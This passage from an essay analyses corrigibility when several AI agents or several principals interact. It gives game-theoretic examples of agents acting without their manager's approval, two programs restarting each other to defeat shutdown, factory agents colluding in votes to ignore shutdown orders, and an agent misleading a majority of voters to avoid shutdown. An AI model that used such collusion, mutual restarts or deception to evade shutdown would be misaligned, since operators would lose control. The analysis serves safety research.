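| First scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Either agent would wait if the other had scrapped its campaign, because waiting is worth 0.49 and launching 0.48. But if both plan to wait, the first agent can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching, because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. Once the first agent launches, the second expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Going back to waiting would then lower the first agent's payoff from −0.10 to −0.18. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to launch, which leaves the manager with nothing to decide.

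Each agent estimates that it would do better if both waited, so they miss a Pareto improvement, as John and David did with their mushroom pizza. A promise to wait is not enough, because the first agent gains by launching even if it is sure the second will wait. A binding agreement would work, and it would return the decision to the manager, unlike the deal between the parts of one agent about its off-switch, which took control away from its operators.

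### When deference survives

The value of the first agent's campaign depends on the second agent's choice. If the second campaign is already running, launching the first moves 40% of the budget to the first campaign, which is worth 0.4(*u₁* − *u₂*). Agrawal and colleagues prove that the first agent will wait exactly when this difference passes the test for a lone agent. The agent expects the difference to be 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384, with a variance of 0.32 if the two values are independent. It would wait only if it expected 0.16 or less.

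The agent fails the test for two reasons. Its low opinion of the other campaign now counts in favour of launching its own, and the manager is more likely to decide wrongly because less is at stake in her decision.

If each campaign had its own budget, the two together would be worth *u₁* + *u₂*. The first campaign would then add *u₁* whatever the second agent did, so the first agent would always wait. For additive payoffs like these, Agrawal and colleagues prove that a group is corrigible if and only if every member is individually corrigible. This holds for any number of agents and nearly any beliefs.

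Small departures from additivity can break the result. Suppose that running both campaigns brings in an extra 0.15. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign now expects to add 0.55 when the other is running, so it launches without asking. Agrawal and colleagues therefore call the additive case "knife-edge". The term fits the theorem, but some groups can tolerate small departures. An agent that expected only 0.1 from its campaign would still wait, even with the extra 0.15.

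A more reliable manager can also help. If she never made mistakes, waiting would always be at least as good as the alternatives, because she would choose the best result still available. In the advertising example, the first agent would wait even if the second launched, as long as β was at most about 0.42. At that threshold, the manager would allow a lone campaign worth 1 about 92% of the time.

But better human judgment doesn't increase deference in every game. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studied two agents unsure whether their interests conflicted. For some beliefs, an agent became more likely to ask for supervision as the human became less rational.

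Some of the failures are also less serious than others. Agrawal and colleagues count a group as incorrigible if an agent would rather switch itself off than wait. In one of the cases they plot, where each agent expects the same from both campaigns, every failure they show either involves an agent that would rather switch itself off or has no equilibrium. The manager might lose a useful campaign, but no agent would launch one without her permission.

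An earlier version of the paper used a different example, in which two countries have AI systems that respond to cyberattacks. If both systems consult their governments, each gets 6, and if both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both consulting is an equilibrium, and so is both acting. If a system thinks the other will consult with probability *q* and otherwise act, consulting is worth 2 + 4*q* and acting is worth 3 + *q*, so it should consult if *q* is above one third. Agrawal and colleagues classify this pair as incorrigible because mutual suspicion can lead both to act. Unlike the advertising agents, these systems need only a credible promise to consult, since neither gains by breaking it.

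### From the parts to the whole, and back

A composite agent may not be corrigible even if every one of its parts is. The two advertising agents are an example if we treat them as one composite agent, because each would defer if it acted alone, but together they don't.

The proof covers only agents that defer because they expect to gain by it. Soares and colleagues wanted agents that would defer even at a loss. Nayebi's agent, which puts deference ahead of its task, should wait regardless of what the other agent does. If both agents were built this way, the manager would keep control of both campaigns.

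But even parts that obey every order may form a whole that nobody can easily stop. In a constructed example, two programs run a server, and each shuts down when the operator tells it to. Each is also instructed to restart the other if it stops, in case it has crashed. So when the operator stops one program, the other restarts it. Neither program disobeys an order addressed to it, but the server keeps running until the operator stops both at once or changes their instructions.

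The 2015 definition requires preserving the programmers' ability to shut down "the system". If we read that phrase as covering both programs, the definition would forbid these restarts, and each program would have to respect orders given to the other. This would solve the problem by making each program responsible for whether people can stop the whole system. A program tested on its own might never have to consider that.

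A whole can also be corrigible when none of its parts is. In another constructed example, three agents each run one shift at a factory, and they decide by majority vote whether to obey an order to shut down. Each agent loses 3 if the factory closes during its own shift and gains 1 if it closes during someone else's, because the orders usually prevent damage to equipment they all use. When an order comes, the agent on shift votes to keep running and the other two outvote it. The factory therefore obeys every order, although each agent would resist those that come during its own shift.

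This corrigibility is fragile because the operators have control only while the agents disagree. The morning and afternoon agents could agree to support each other's votes. If there is one order per shift, each of them would save 3 a day and give up 1, and the factory would ignore two orders out of three.

### When the principal has parts

So far, the agents have had one principal with consistent wishes. Agrawal and colleagues leave groups of principals for later work and expect them to be harder to serve. But even one person can give conflicting orders at different times.

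Suppose an editor tells an assistant on Monday to use British spelling all month, and on Wednesday asks it for a report. The report should use British spelling, because Monday's order still applies. An agent can't obey only its principal's present self, since every order is given before the agent carries it out. If the editor asks for American spelling on Thursday, the assistant should switch. The natural rule is that the latest order takes precedence, but under that rule Odysseus's crew would have had to untie him from the mast when he asked, even though he had earlier ordered them not to.

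Suppose five editors vote on the spelling. Four say "British" and the last says "American". If the assistant treats each vote as a new instruction that replaces the previous one, it will use American spelling. If the same editors had voted in reverse order, it would have used British spelling, so every editor would want to vote last. The assistant should instead count the five votes to reach one decision, and let the latest decision replace earlier ones.

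An editor who changes her mind and five editors who disagree raise the same problem, which is how to combine conflicting orders into one course of action. With a group, the orders can also conflict within a single decision. Somebody also has to settle when a decision is final, or an editor who lost could call another vote after the others had gone home.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, propose a rule that combines rank with time. The developer's software gives each instruction a level of authority based on where it came from. When instructions conflict, the one with the higher level wins, or the later one if their levels are equal. The researchers tested language models on 853 tasks with up to 12 levels, counting a task as correct only if the model followed every instruction that should have prevailed. Even the best models got fewer than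 half the tasks right, though newer ones may do better. The rule also doesn't suit the five editors, because if they have equal rank, the instruction from whichever editor speaks last wins.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a weighted sum of the users' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and adds constraints. The agent must not put a lower-ranking person's request ahead of a conflicting request from someone more senior, and it may share private information only with people permitted to see it. Suppose a chief executive wants to stop a project, five engineers want to continue it, and getting their way is worth 1 to each of the six. With equal weights, the sum favours continuing by 5 to 1, but the rule about rank requires the agent to stop the project.

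In tests of 26 models, even leading ones often failed to keep their priorities stable when users disagreed. The tests used rules and weights fixed in advance, so they don't show how to choose the weights. An agent could report a conflict to someone with the authority to resolve it, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* suggests, but this doesn't help when the people with the most authority disagree.

Weighing people's wishes also gives them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose an assistant sets an office's temperature to the average of what two people ask for. Ann wants 20 degrees and Ben wants 24, so they get 22 if both are honest. But if Ben asks for 28, he gets the 24 he wants. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) applies a theorem by Allan Gibbard to this problem. Roughly, the theorem is that people can manipulate any rule for making collective decisions unless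 the rule lets one person dictate the outcome or allows only two outcomes.

Fickinger and colleagues suggest learning from what people do when they have to live with the results. Ben would be less likely to exaggerate if he first had to work at 28 degrees in his own room. They prove that if people care enough about these direct results, honesty is always their best strategy. In a vote among three people with three options, giving the direct results as much weight as the group's decision reduces the share of possible preferences open to manipulation from one third to one ninth.

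Shutting an agent down is a yes-or-no decision, so a group can use a simple vote without giving its members a reason to lie. But the group still has to decide how many votes a shutdown needs. If one vote is enough, any member can stop useful work. If a group of five requires a majority, an agent trying to avoid shutdown has to mislead only three members.
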